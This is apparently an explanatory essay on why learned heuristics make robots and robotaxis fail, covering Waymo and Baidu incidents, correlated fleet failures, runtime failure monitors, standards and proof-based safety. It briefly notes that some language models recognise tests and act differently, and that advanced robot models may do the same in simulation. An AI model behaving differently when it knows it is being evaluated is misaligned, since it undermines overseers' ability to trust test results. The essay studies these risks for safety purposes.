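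California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from November 11. A department spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Its recall for the closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles and does not yet have a final remedy (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

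Another recall of the same size concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had updated the software before filing that recall. The cars may have misread the gestures, or read them correctly and given priority to something else, such as a green light.

### Waymo on flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through and slowed down, but still drove into it.

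The car must have detected the water, since it slowed down. Slowing down is a good rule of thumb for puddles, but it doesn't help if the water is deep enough to make a car lose control. Waymo may have written this response as a rule, or the software may have learned it from drives through shallow water. It may also have been too hard to judge the water's depth from its surface. In that case, a better model of the road would not have helped unless the software also treated uncertainty about depth as a reason to stop.

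The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. These measures reduce how often cars encounter deep water but don't change how they respond to it. On May 11, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to amend its report with a description of the final remedy, which was still under development.

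### Tesla and robots off the road

As with Uber's test car, crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems are hard to interpret because a person is supposed to supervise the system. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using Autopilot were paying attention. In April 2024, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate, because crashes had continued. A crash of this kind happens only when the system fails and the driver doesn't step in, so the number of crashes doesn't measure how often the system failed.

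Another NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, is more relevant to brittleness. It followed four crashes in which Tesla's more advanced system was driving in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The learned system may have failed because the conditions were unusual, or the cameras' view may have been blocked, which is a different problem from a network misinterpreting a clear image.

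The federal order that makes companies report driverless crashes doesn't apply to robots in homes, warehouses or factories. Employers have to report serious injuries at work, but they don't have to include the robot's camera images, software version or predictions. Without these, investigators can't tell whether a learned shortcut, a badly placed sensor or a loose bolt caused the injury. Controlled tests on robot arms are therefore better evidence than injury reports of which cues the robots' policies rely on.

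### What repeated failure after a patch suggests

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in April and May 2026 and, despite an update in June, did so again in October and November. The update may have taught the cars to handle the reported closures but not closures in general, as we would expect if they relied on particular signs or arrangements of cones. A person who understands that workers may be in a closed lane can apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar arrangement.

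But repeated failures can also have other causes. The simplest is that the cars drove more. NHTSA's finding about school buses compares the number of incidents before and after the update, not the rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NHTSA counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the following 50 weeks. Most would have happened after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 0.6. The rate per mile would have fallen even more, because Waymo's weekly mileage roughly doubled over the year. Children are still at risk, though, if the cars still pass school buses, even less often.

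Austin had 19 incidents by late November and only four more by late January, which fits a partial improvement, although the later period included the winter holidays. Given these numbers, NHTSA's majority seems to include incidents from other sources, probably Waymo's own reports. Publicity could also have affected the counts by leading schools to check their bus cameras more carefully.

A later software version can introduce a new fault with the same effect as an old one. Waymo's November recall lists 11 closed-lane incidents, all within six weeks. The first was on October 1, about 14 weeks after Waymo's cars started returning to freeways. If there were none during the summer, something probably changed around October, such as the software, the routes or the amount of construction at night. Alternatively, Waymo may have listed only incidents from October 1 onward.

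The 11 incidents may also involve fewer than 11 separate faults or places. Three cars entered the same closure on November 9. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so counting cars is a poor way to estimate how many kinds of closure the software mishandles.

Finally, the update may have fixed one cause while another remained. In the January school-bus incident, for example, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's filings on school buses and construction zones both describe software that gave too much weight to a competing priority. If that weighting is the main problem, the cars may have a reasonable model of the road but choose badly between staying stopped and keeping out of the way, or between a closed lane and a hazard in an open one.

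A crash can also happen without any fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. To judge the car's driving, investigators need to know whether it had slowed enough for a street with children and a crossing guard nearby, and whether a careful driver could have avoided the collision.

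Investigators often depend on the company for such information, and companies don't always volunteer the important parts. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on how it had handled the 2023 crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. In its first meetings with regulators such as NHTSA, Cruise tried to show a video of the whole crash but didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise employees said they had discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies. The law firm, which was working for Cruise and its owner General Motors, found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead. But in its first statements to the press, Cruise mentioned the Nissan and not the pull-over.

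Engineers with access to a car's recorded data could replay an incident in a simulator, changing one thing at a time. Suppose a car drove into a closed lane, and engineers replay the incident without the traffic in the neighbouring lane. If the car now stays out, the traffic influenced its decision, and it may have recognised the closure. If it still drives in, but stays out when the engineers replace the cones with a more common type, it was probably relying on what the cones looked like.

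## Why these errors are more dangerous in machines that move

When a chatbot misjudges whether a glass will slip, it prints a wrong sentence, and nothing breaks unless someone acts on it. A robot arm that makes the same misjudgement drops the glass. The full argument that brittle heuristics are more dangerous in robots and cars than in software has five premises:

- Physical acts often can't be undone.
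- There may be no time for a person to approve an action.
- Stopping can itself be unsafe.
- Tests in simulation only estimate what will happen in the world.
- Machines that share a model share its blind spots.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of physical AI, consider irreversibility the most dangerous property of such systems. Nobody can undo a spill of boiling water the way a programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup.

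A heuristic has to be more reliable in a robot than in a coding agent, because a robot can't always undo its mistakes. A coding agent can discard a failed attempt and try again, as in the search for a proof, but a robot that breaks a glass can't reverse the damage.

Physical mistakes aren't always harder to undo than digital ones. A warehouse robot can move a parcel from the wrong shelf to the right one, while a hospital can't take back a leaked medical record. The concern about irreversible harm is therefore strongest for machines whose ordinary mistakes can injure someone, such as cars and cooking robots, and weak for a robot that only sorts parcels.

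### No time to ask

A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second, so it travels about 100 metres in the five seconds a remote assistant might need to read and answer a question. A glass that tips off a 90 cm counter hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. In such cases the machine has to respond correctly on its own.

Robots have time to ask for help before many dangerous choices. A household robot about to mix two cleaning products, for example, could wait for an answer if it recognised the need to ask. Brittle heuristics make that recognition less likely. A policy that reaches for the place where an object stood in training makes the same movement whether or not the object is still there, so the object's absence may not trigger a request for help. But robots that ask too readily can overwhelm the people who answer, as Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist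 Robots*.

Some software, such as programs that trade shares, also acts too fast for human review. But a developer can usually choose to delay a trade or an email until someone approves it.

### When stopping is unsafe

Most programs can stop safely when something goes wrong, and so can many factory robots, which is why they have emergency stop buttons. But a drone that switches off its rotors falls, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in the path of a train.

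On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, according to a police figure reported by Firstpost. Caixin Global (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended the stopped cars.

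*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. One passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road. Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause by September, so the lost-contact explanation remains unconfirmed (FintecDaily, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026). If it is right, the rule would have been reasonable for one car on a quiet street but was dangerous on a fast road. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspect that the designers hadn't allowed for many cars stopping at once.

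When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach a stopped state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's definition should include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that waits for remote help in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not stop arguably doesn't qualify as one that can always reach safety without a person taking over.

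Stopping when unsure often works on city streets, but it can fail in the unusual situations that make a car unsure. A rule to move out of traffic is no better. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because its software tried to get out of traffic after a collision. To choose well between stopping, pulling over and driving on, a car needs some model of where it is and what is likely to happen there next.

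### Tests that only estimate

Before releasing a program that edits files, a developer can test it on an exact copy of those files, but nobody can make an exact copy of a street or a kitchen. Sinha and colleagues point out that testing a robot's safety in the real world is itself unsafe. Developers therefore have to rely heavily on question tests, simulators and limited physical trials, all of which can miss a shortcut.

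Alt and colleagues also expect advanced robot models to learn to recognise simulated scenes as tests, as some language models already do with written tests. A much simpler policy could have a similar problem if its training data included both simulated and real images. It might have learned to act differently in each, and good behaviour in the simulator would then reveal little about its behaviour in a real kitchen.

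Software that deals with people or other companies' systems is also hard to test realistically, so this too is a difference of degree. But a fault that testing misses in a robot is more likely to show up first as an injury.

### Action safety and decision safety

*Action safety* means not hitting things and staying within limits on force and speed. *Decision safety* means choosing an act that is right in its context. Sinha and colleagues call these physical and semantic safety. Their examples of semantic safety include not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and not leaving a blanket on a space heater.

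Engineers can often state action safety as a set of physical states to avoid, and they have decades of experience in enforcing such limits. One simple rule limits how fast an arm may approach a person:

approach speed ≤ *k*(*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>),

where *d* is the distance between them, *d*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest distance allowed, and *k* sets how early the arm slows down. With *k* = 2 per second and *d*<sub>min</sub> = 20 cm, the arm may approach at 60 cm per second from half a metre away, but at only 10 cm per second from 25 cm. If the person stands still and the arm obeys the rule, it never gets closer than 20 cm, whatever movement the learned policy proposes.

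Limits on a robot arm's speed and force don't account for what the arm is holding. Suppose a robot has learned to take the water bottle from the left end of a shelf, and someone has put bleach there instead. The robot could pour the bleach into a drinking glass while staying within those limits.

Heuristics mainly threaten decision safety, but they can also undermine action safety if it depends on learned perception. The speed rule depends on the distance *d*, and a detector that finds people by their orange vests gives no distance for a person who isn't wearing one. A force sensor that stops the arm on contact doesn't have this weakness. The perception problem is more serious for cars because they have to avoid contact altogether.

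Conventional safety engineering covers much of the danger, particularly for slow arms with good force sensors, but it covers less of what general-purpose robots are supposed to do. Alt and colleagues note that existing standards aim to prevent harmful impacts, and that most tasks involving contact currently require a safety fence or similar equipment, which would defeat the purpose of a robot that helps someone out of bed. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) lists errors in unfamiliar situations among the failures that traditional methods can't handle alone. Engineers could add a rule about bleach, but Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such rule.

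They also see no sharp line between the two kinds of safety. Decision errors typically depend more on context and take longer to cause harm. A blanket might lie on a heater for some time before it catches fire, which gives a person a chance to remove it, but only if someone is there and notices.

### A thousand robots with one blind spot

Harm from one robot is usually local. A dropped pan or a crash can injure the people nearby, whereas wrong medical advice from a popular chatbot can reach millions, so not every robot error should be treated as a potential catastrophe. The harm can spread further when a company runs a thousand copies of the same robot, because they can all make the same error.

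Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 robots. In the first, each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. In the second, the robots are identical, and all of them fail under one rare condition, which arises on 1 day in 1,000.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any failure | 37% | 99.9% |
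| Days with ten or more failures | 1 in about 25,000 years | 1 in 1,000 days |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | practically 0 | 69% |

Over 1,000 days, the first fleet's worst day will probably bring five or six failures. The second fleet has a 63% chance of at least one day with 1,000 failures. If the company can send technicians to 20 robots a day, the first fleet will almost never exceed that capacity, while the second would need 50 days to recover from such a day.

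The example also shows how misleading a clean record can be. After a year, the company has 365,000 robot-days without a failure. If errors are independent, the rule used earlier for fatal crashes gives an upper limit of 3/365,000 on the daily failure rate, or about 1 in 120,000. But for a condition that affects every robot at once, the company has observed only 365 days, so the limit is 3/365, or about 1 in 120.

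Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. If *N* robots each fail with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures on the same day, the variance of the daily total is

*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

For this fleet, a correlation of just 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as with independent errors.

Machines that share a blind spot may still fail at different times. If robotaxis misread a rare arrangement of barriers, only the cars that reach those barriers are affected, so the same mistake turns up in different places over several months. Many machines fail at once only when they share a trigger, such as a snowstorm, a faulty update or a lost connection.

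According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. On the day of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the delays added to congestion.

Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 40, so nobody waits long. If a blackout raises demand to 130 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 18 minutes to reach a person. Smith noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

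This case and the one in Wuhan show that a procedure that makes sense for one car can fail when a whole fleet follows it. Neither case is known to involve a learned shortcut.

### Do shared models really fail together?

Sharing a model can also make robots worse at catching each other's mistakes. If two robots inspect the same scene and each independently misses a hazard 1 time in 1,000, both will miss it 1 time in a million. If they run the same model on the same image, both could miss it 1 time in 1,000.

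*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about decisions such as hiring. When several employers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each employer would otherwise have used. The result doesn't carry over to robots that merely work in separate homes, because they don't choose from a shared pool as the employers do.

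Robots from different companies could also share blind spots if the companies start from the same base model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested this idea with image and language models. It measured how often all the systems fail the same person, relative to a base rate. If that base rate is what independent errors would produce, the two inspecting robots would score 1,000 if they were identical and 1 if their errors were independent.

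Models built on the same base model did not always fail together more often, but training only a simple final layer led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model. A company might therefore reduce shared failures by running several separately trained versions, but it would have to test each one.

### Human drivers and fleet-wide fixes

People drive by heuristics too, and Waymo's crash record suggests that a machine can drive more safely on average. Human errors also cluster to some extent, for example on the first snowy morning of winter. But drivers differ in experience, habits and caution, so they are less likely than identical cars to make the same mistake in the same situation. Robotaxis could therefore be safer overall even though their errors are more likely to cluster.

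Unlike human drivers, all the machines in a fleet can receive the same fix. Waymo responded to the blackout with updates for its whole fleet. In the example above, either fleet would have about 3,650 failures in ten years if nothing changed. If the company permanently fixed the shared blind spot after the first bad day, the expected total for the identical robots would fall to about 970. Independent errors with many different causes would need many fixes.

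This is a strong reply to the worry about shared failure, but it has limits. The fix comes too late for anyone hurt before it arrives. It also has to address the cause, not just the reported cases, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after an update. An update can also spread a new fault as quickly as a fix, as apparently happened with the school buses. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities.

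Fixes may also be slower for robots in homes and hospitals. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may require someone to visit each site. A permanent network connection would avoid this, but it creates security and privacy risks.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) supports parts of this argument, though it covers general-purpose AI, not specialised driving software. It warns that failures of AI agents can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene. In February 2026, it reported that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not yet do useful physical work such as housework. VLAs still coped poorly with unusual object shapes and unexpected events, and researchers were still working on how to prevent injuries and property damage. The low success rates on unfamiliar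 tasks in RoboColosseum's autumn trials fit this assessment.

An experiment on how AI systems can acquire unintended goals closely parallels the experiments with moved objects. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that agents built on the same base model may fail together, but they describe the evidence from deployed systems as limited. The Wuhan stoppage, which happened after they published, doesn't add to that evidence because its reported cause was a lost connection, not an error the cars had all learned.

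## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation

If a robot detects an unfamiliar situation, it can slow down or ask for help before its rule of thumb fails. Developers therefore add *runtime monitors*, separate components that check a system while it runs and can issue a warning, stop the system or override it. A typical monitor repeatedly computes a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

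### Scores of how unusual an input is

The simplest monitors measure how far the current input is from the training data. Plain distance is misleading because some features vary much more than others. Suppose a network describes each scene by two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 in the training data. A change of 1 is ordinary for the first feature and extreme for the second. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account. If *x* is the list of features, μ their average in training and Σ a matrix that records how much they vary and how they vary together, the squared distance is

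(*x* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − μ).

In the example, a change of 1 adds 0.25 if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to the features that a VLA computes just before its output. The monitor needs only the demonstrations used to train the policy, which helps because collecting failures can damage the robot. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two small networks instead. The first has random weights that never change, and the second learns to copy the first one's outputs on successful runs. The second network usually copies poorly on unfamiliar inputs, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the score.

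Both methods depend on features the policy has already learned. A detector that finds people by their orange vests may represent a person without a vest much like an empty aisle, and the monitor would then detect nothing unusual.

False alarms are also common, because an unfamiliar scene can be harmless. A new tablecloth may raise the novelty score even though the robot can still pick up the cup. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares five standard novelty scores on π<sub>0.5</sub>. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

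### Disagreement

A second approach is to train several models and raise an alarm when their outputs differ. This can work because models that score alike on ordinary pictures can score differently on pixelated ones, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. But if all the models have learned the orange rule, they will all classify the aisle as empty and no alarm will be raised. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that such methods can miss a change when the policy remains confidently wrong. Running several models also takes more computing time.

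A monitor can also sample several actions from one policy in the same situation and check how much they differ. A large spread can be harmless, since a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. Römer and colleagues therefore measure *entropy*, which stays fairly low when the actions fall into a few tight groups and rises when they are scattered.

Repeated sampling is slow. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 67 milliseconds for one ordinary query to π<sub>0.5</sub> and 224 milliseconds with a monitor that samples repeatedly. Seligmann and colleagues found a signal that is faster to compute. Suppose a policy plans 20 steps, carries out ten and then plans again. The unused half of the old plan covers the same period as the first half of the new one, so the monitor can compare them with almost no extra computation. A persistent mismatch suggests that the policy is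 not handling the situation well.

This signal misses a robot that has stopped making progress without behaving erratically. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore treats erratic behaviour as a separate kind of failure from stalling or drifting. Seligmann and colleagues raise an alarm if either their mismatch score or the Mahalanobis distance is too high. The mismatch score did better when π<sub>0.5</sub> handled blocks, and the distance did better when another policy, X-VLA, worked with a drawer.

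### What conformal prediction guarantees

Someone still has to choose the threshold. *Conformal prediction* does this with a set of successful runs that the developer keeps for calibration. Suppose there are 19 of them, and the monitor records the highest score in each. The developer sets the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful run is of the same kind, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20. More generally, with *n* calibration runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

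⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

when the scores are in ascending order (the brackets mean rounding up).

The argument holds whatever the shape of the scores' distribution, but it assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the new run with any calibration run would not change the probabilities. A robot in a different kitchen violates this assumption, so its false-alarm rate may be much higher than α.

The guarantee also says nothing about missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it perfectly.

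Römer and colleagues' tests show both limits. The team set its thresholds to target false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. With a threshold rule that the guarantee covers, the monitor flagged 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures. Many of the test runs had altered objects or positions, which breaks exchangeability. The team had also reused its calibration runs for training, which the proof doesn't strictly allow. A more sensitive rule without a guarantee caught 91% of failures but flagged 35% of successful runs.

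With recorded failures as well as successes, a developer can also set a minimum detection rate. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in 14 simulated experiments, counting a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. For false-alarm limits of 15% to 50%, the method set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the experiments because the data could not support both the false-alarm limit and the minimum detection rate. In the other experiments, both held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these experiments, compared with at most 21% for a standard conformal method. Some of that gap may exist because the standard method had to set a threshold in every experiment, including the hardest ones.

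### Reading the policy's activations

Other monitors learn to detect failure from the policy's internal activations. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network, trained on both successful and failed runs, that reads a VLA's last-layer activations and outputs a failure score. When π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, a variant of π<sub>0</sub>, was failing, its activations tended to move into the same region whatever the task, which would explain how a monitor trained on some tasks can work on others. Reading the activations adds less than 1% to the policy's computing time.

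In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe, using only successful runs, to estimate what share of the task remains. The score is the probe's estimate minus the expected share, which is 1 − *t*/μ after *t* seconds of a task that usually takes μ seconds. Ten seconds into a task that usually takes 20, the expected share is 0.5. If the probe's estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.3, which suggests that the robot has fallen behind.

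The progress probe often raises the alarm late, because a robot takes time to fall behind. In simulation, with false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% by halfway, 54% by three quarters and 64% by the end. A version of the monitor from *SAFE* that also uses earlier activations had detected 11%, 37%, 59% and 72% at the same points.

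Bhardwaj and colleagues used 120 runs of a real arm to measure how often each monitor scored a moment after a failure higher than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The progress probe reached 78% overall, the best of the monitors they compared, but only 26% when the arm poured coffee beans. A few spilled beans take up little of the image, so the policy's activations may hardly change. The results for individual tasks are imprecise because each task had only ten failed runs.

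### Warnings on real robots

Munn and colleagues tested their monitor on a physical humanoid. The monitor was trained on normal movement in simulation and detects unexpected readings from the robot's own sensors. It flagged 56 of 63 runs with deliberate disturbances, such as pushes, extra loads and motor failures, and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. With so few normal runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is wide, from 0.2% to 32%. The monitor tracks only the robot's body, so it would not flag a humanoid that smoothly picked up the wrong bottle.

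For tasks with objects, the best results vary widely:

| Task on a real robot | Source | Balanced accuracy | Share of the run elapsed at first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a chair | Römer and colleagues | 0.96 | 27% |
| Stacking plates | Liu and colleagues | 0.90 | 16% to 21% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | Römer and colleagues | 0.85 | 33% |
| Picking up cubes | Liu and colleagues | 0.80 | 16% to 27% |
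| Folding cloth | Liu and colleagues | 0.71 | 22% to 52% |

(The ranges follow from two accuracy scores that Liu and colleagues report, which don't determine the exact time.)

Liu and colleagues' monitor predicts how the scene will look after the robot's next planned movements and scores both that prediction and the current image. In principle, it can flag a movement before the arm makes it. In the real trials, it only recorded its alarms, so the results don't show how many failures a timely response would have prevented.

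An alarm that comes early in a task may still be too late to help. If a robot drops a glass two seconds into a 20-second task, an alarm at three seconds looks early in the table, even though the glass has already fallen. Podolinsky and colleagues' measure counts only alarms that came in time. It is the share of failures caught, averaged across all false-alarm rates up to 40%, so guessing would score about 20%. On a real robot, their monitor scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones.

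### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 moment in 10,000 is truly novel, and a monitor catches 95% of novel moments while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In a million moments we would expect:

| | Novel | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. The monitor is good at telling unfamiliar moments from ordinary ones, but ordinary moments are so common that a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

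The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *b* is the share of moments that are novel, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*bd*/(*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the alarms to be right in this example, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, requiring both to agree would make 47% of alarms right and still catch 90% of novel moments. In practice, two monitors that read the same camera or the same policy will often make the same mistake. Checking consecutive frames also helps less than it seems to, because nearly identical frames tend to produce the same mistake.

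Laboratory tests include many failures, so a smaller share of alarms are false than would be with a robot that rarely fails. With Römer and colleagues' more sensitive rule, 72% of alarms would be correct if half of all runs failed, but only 2.6% if one run in 100 failed.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If only 0.94% of alarms are real, slowing down is worthwhile when the harm it prevents in a real case is more than about 106 times the loss from a needless slowdown. Calling a person is a greater burden. If the monitor checks once a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour for each robot, or 600 a minute for a fleet of 1,000. A sensible design might slow the robot at a low threshold and call someone only at a much higher one.

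### What can follow an alarm

A robot that detects an unfamiliar situation can hand control to a simpler program whose behaviour engineers have verified. The handover must happen early enough for that program to prevent an accident. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the alarm comes 30 metres before an obstacle, the car will hit it even if its braking controller has been verified. Stopping can itself be unsafe, so Munn and colleagues' humanoid has several prepared responses, including a safe stop, a controlled fall and a recovery movement.

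The monitor could also help the policy finish the task. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor predicts both that a failure is approaching and what type it will be. In one demonstration, the monitor paused the robot as it was about to miss a toy mushroom. A correction moved the gripper towards the mushroom, and the policy then completed the grasp. They present a few such examples but do not measure how often the method works.

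A person assisting remotely can supply knowledge the machine lacks, but only if there is time. That person can also be wrong, as in the school-bus incident in Austin. A company can instead bar its machines from a whole class of roads or tasks, as Waymo did with freeways. A ban doesn't require the machine to recognise each unfamiliar situation, but the company has to know which class to ban, and it usually learns that from earlier failures.

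A *safety filter* checks every movement the policy proposes, whether or not there has been an alarm. It changes any that would break a limit, such as the earlier rule that an arm may approach a person no faster than *k*(*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>).

The rule's guarantee depends on the true distance *d*, but the filter has only an estimate. If the perception system overestimates the distance by *e*, the filter lets the arm approach until the estimate equals *d*<sub>min</sub>, at which point the true distance is *d*<sub>min</sub> − *e*. With a minimum of 20 cm and an overestimate of 15 cm, the arm comes within 5 cm of the person. With an overestimate of 25 cm, the arm makes contact with the person before the filter stops it.

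Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from every estimate. This restores the guarantee as long as the error never exceeds that limit, but they will have measured it only under conditions they knew about. A sensor that works differently from the camera, such as a laser scanner or a contact sensor, is a better safeguard because it is less likely to fail in the same situations.

### What standards ask for

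Four standards deal with parts of this problem. They are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that road vehicles cause when nothing in them is broken, for example when a camera system misreads an unusual truck. It classifies situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards, search for unknown ones and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

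A company can use its records to estimate how often it will meet new types of unusual situations. If it has recorded 1,000 unusual situations and 50 of them are of a type it has seen only once, the chance that the next one will be of a new type is roughly 50/1,000, or 5%. Like conformal prediction, this estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it is of little use for conditions such as the first winter in a new city.

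UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires the developer of an autonomous vehicle to produce a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The case has to cover machine learning and describe how the developer will notice after launch that an assumption in the case was wrong. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular test for novelty.

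ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific about learned components in road vehicles. It covers choosing training data, testing the trained model, making the safety argument and monitoring the system in use. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional ISO document that can later become a full standard.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires a risk assessment and sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. These requirements work well when a conventional controller enforces the limits, but the standard offers no accepted way to certify that a learned policy will choose the right action in an unfamiliar situation. It also doesn't cover household robots.

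### The EU Machinery Regulation

From January 20, 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive and, unlike the standards, is binding. It covers most robots sold in the EU but not ordinary road cars, which have their own approval rules. For machines with what it calls self-evolving behaviour, it requires that:

- the control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space
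- the machine must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, which have to be kept for a year
- it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe

An independent body must assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. This requirement could apply to a machine-learned person detector that stops an arm. It might not apply to a VLA that chooses what the arm picks up, if a conventional limiter performs the safety function. Whether the requirement applies therefore depends largely on what counts as a safety function.

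The word "self-evolving" is also ambiguous. It clearly applies to a robot that keeps learning after it is sold, but less clearly to a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze.

### Proofs against an explicit world model

A more ambitious proposal is to prove in advance that a machine will behave safely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise requirement stating what must not happen, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the requirement in that model. Unlike a road test, the proof can cover every situation in the model, including those too dangerous to stage.

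*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining verification with learning. For example, a warehouse delivery robot would learn a model of its surroundings while a verifier repeatedly checked its policy against a rule such as "deliver the package and never collide". The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test a complete system.

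The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the model. In Delgrange's example, the robot has learned mostly from the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never recorded the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relied on the model would approve the route, and planners tend to choose routes that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

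Small errors in a model can add up over many steps. Suppose that at each step the model's probability for any event can be wrong by at most ε. Over *T* steps, the probability of a collision can then be wrong by up to *T*ε. If the chance of a collision in 1,000 steps is one in a million according to a proof based on the model, but ε is 0.0001, the true chance could be as high as about 10%. To guarantee a chance of no more than two in a million, ε could be no more than one in a billion. Nobody could establish that accuracy for a busy warehouse just by watching it for a few weeks.

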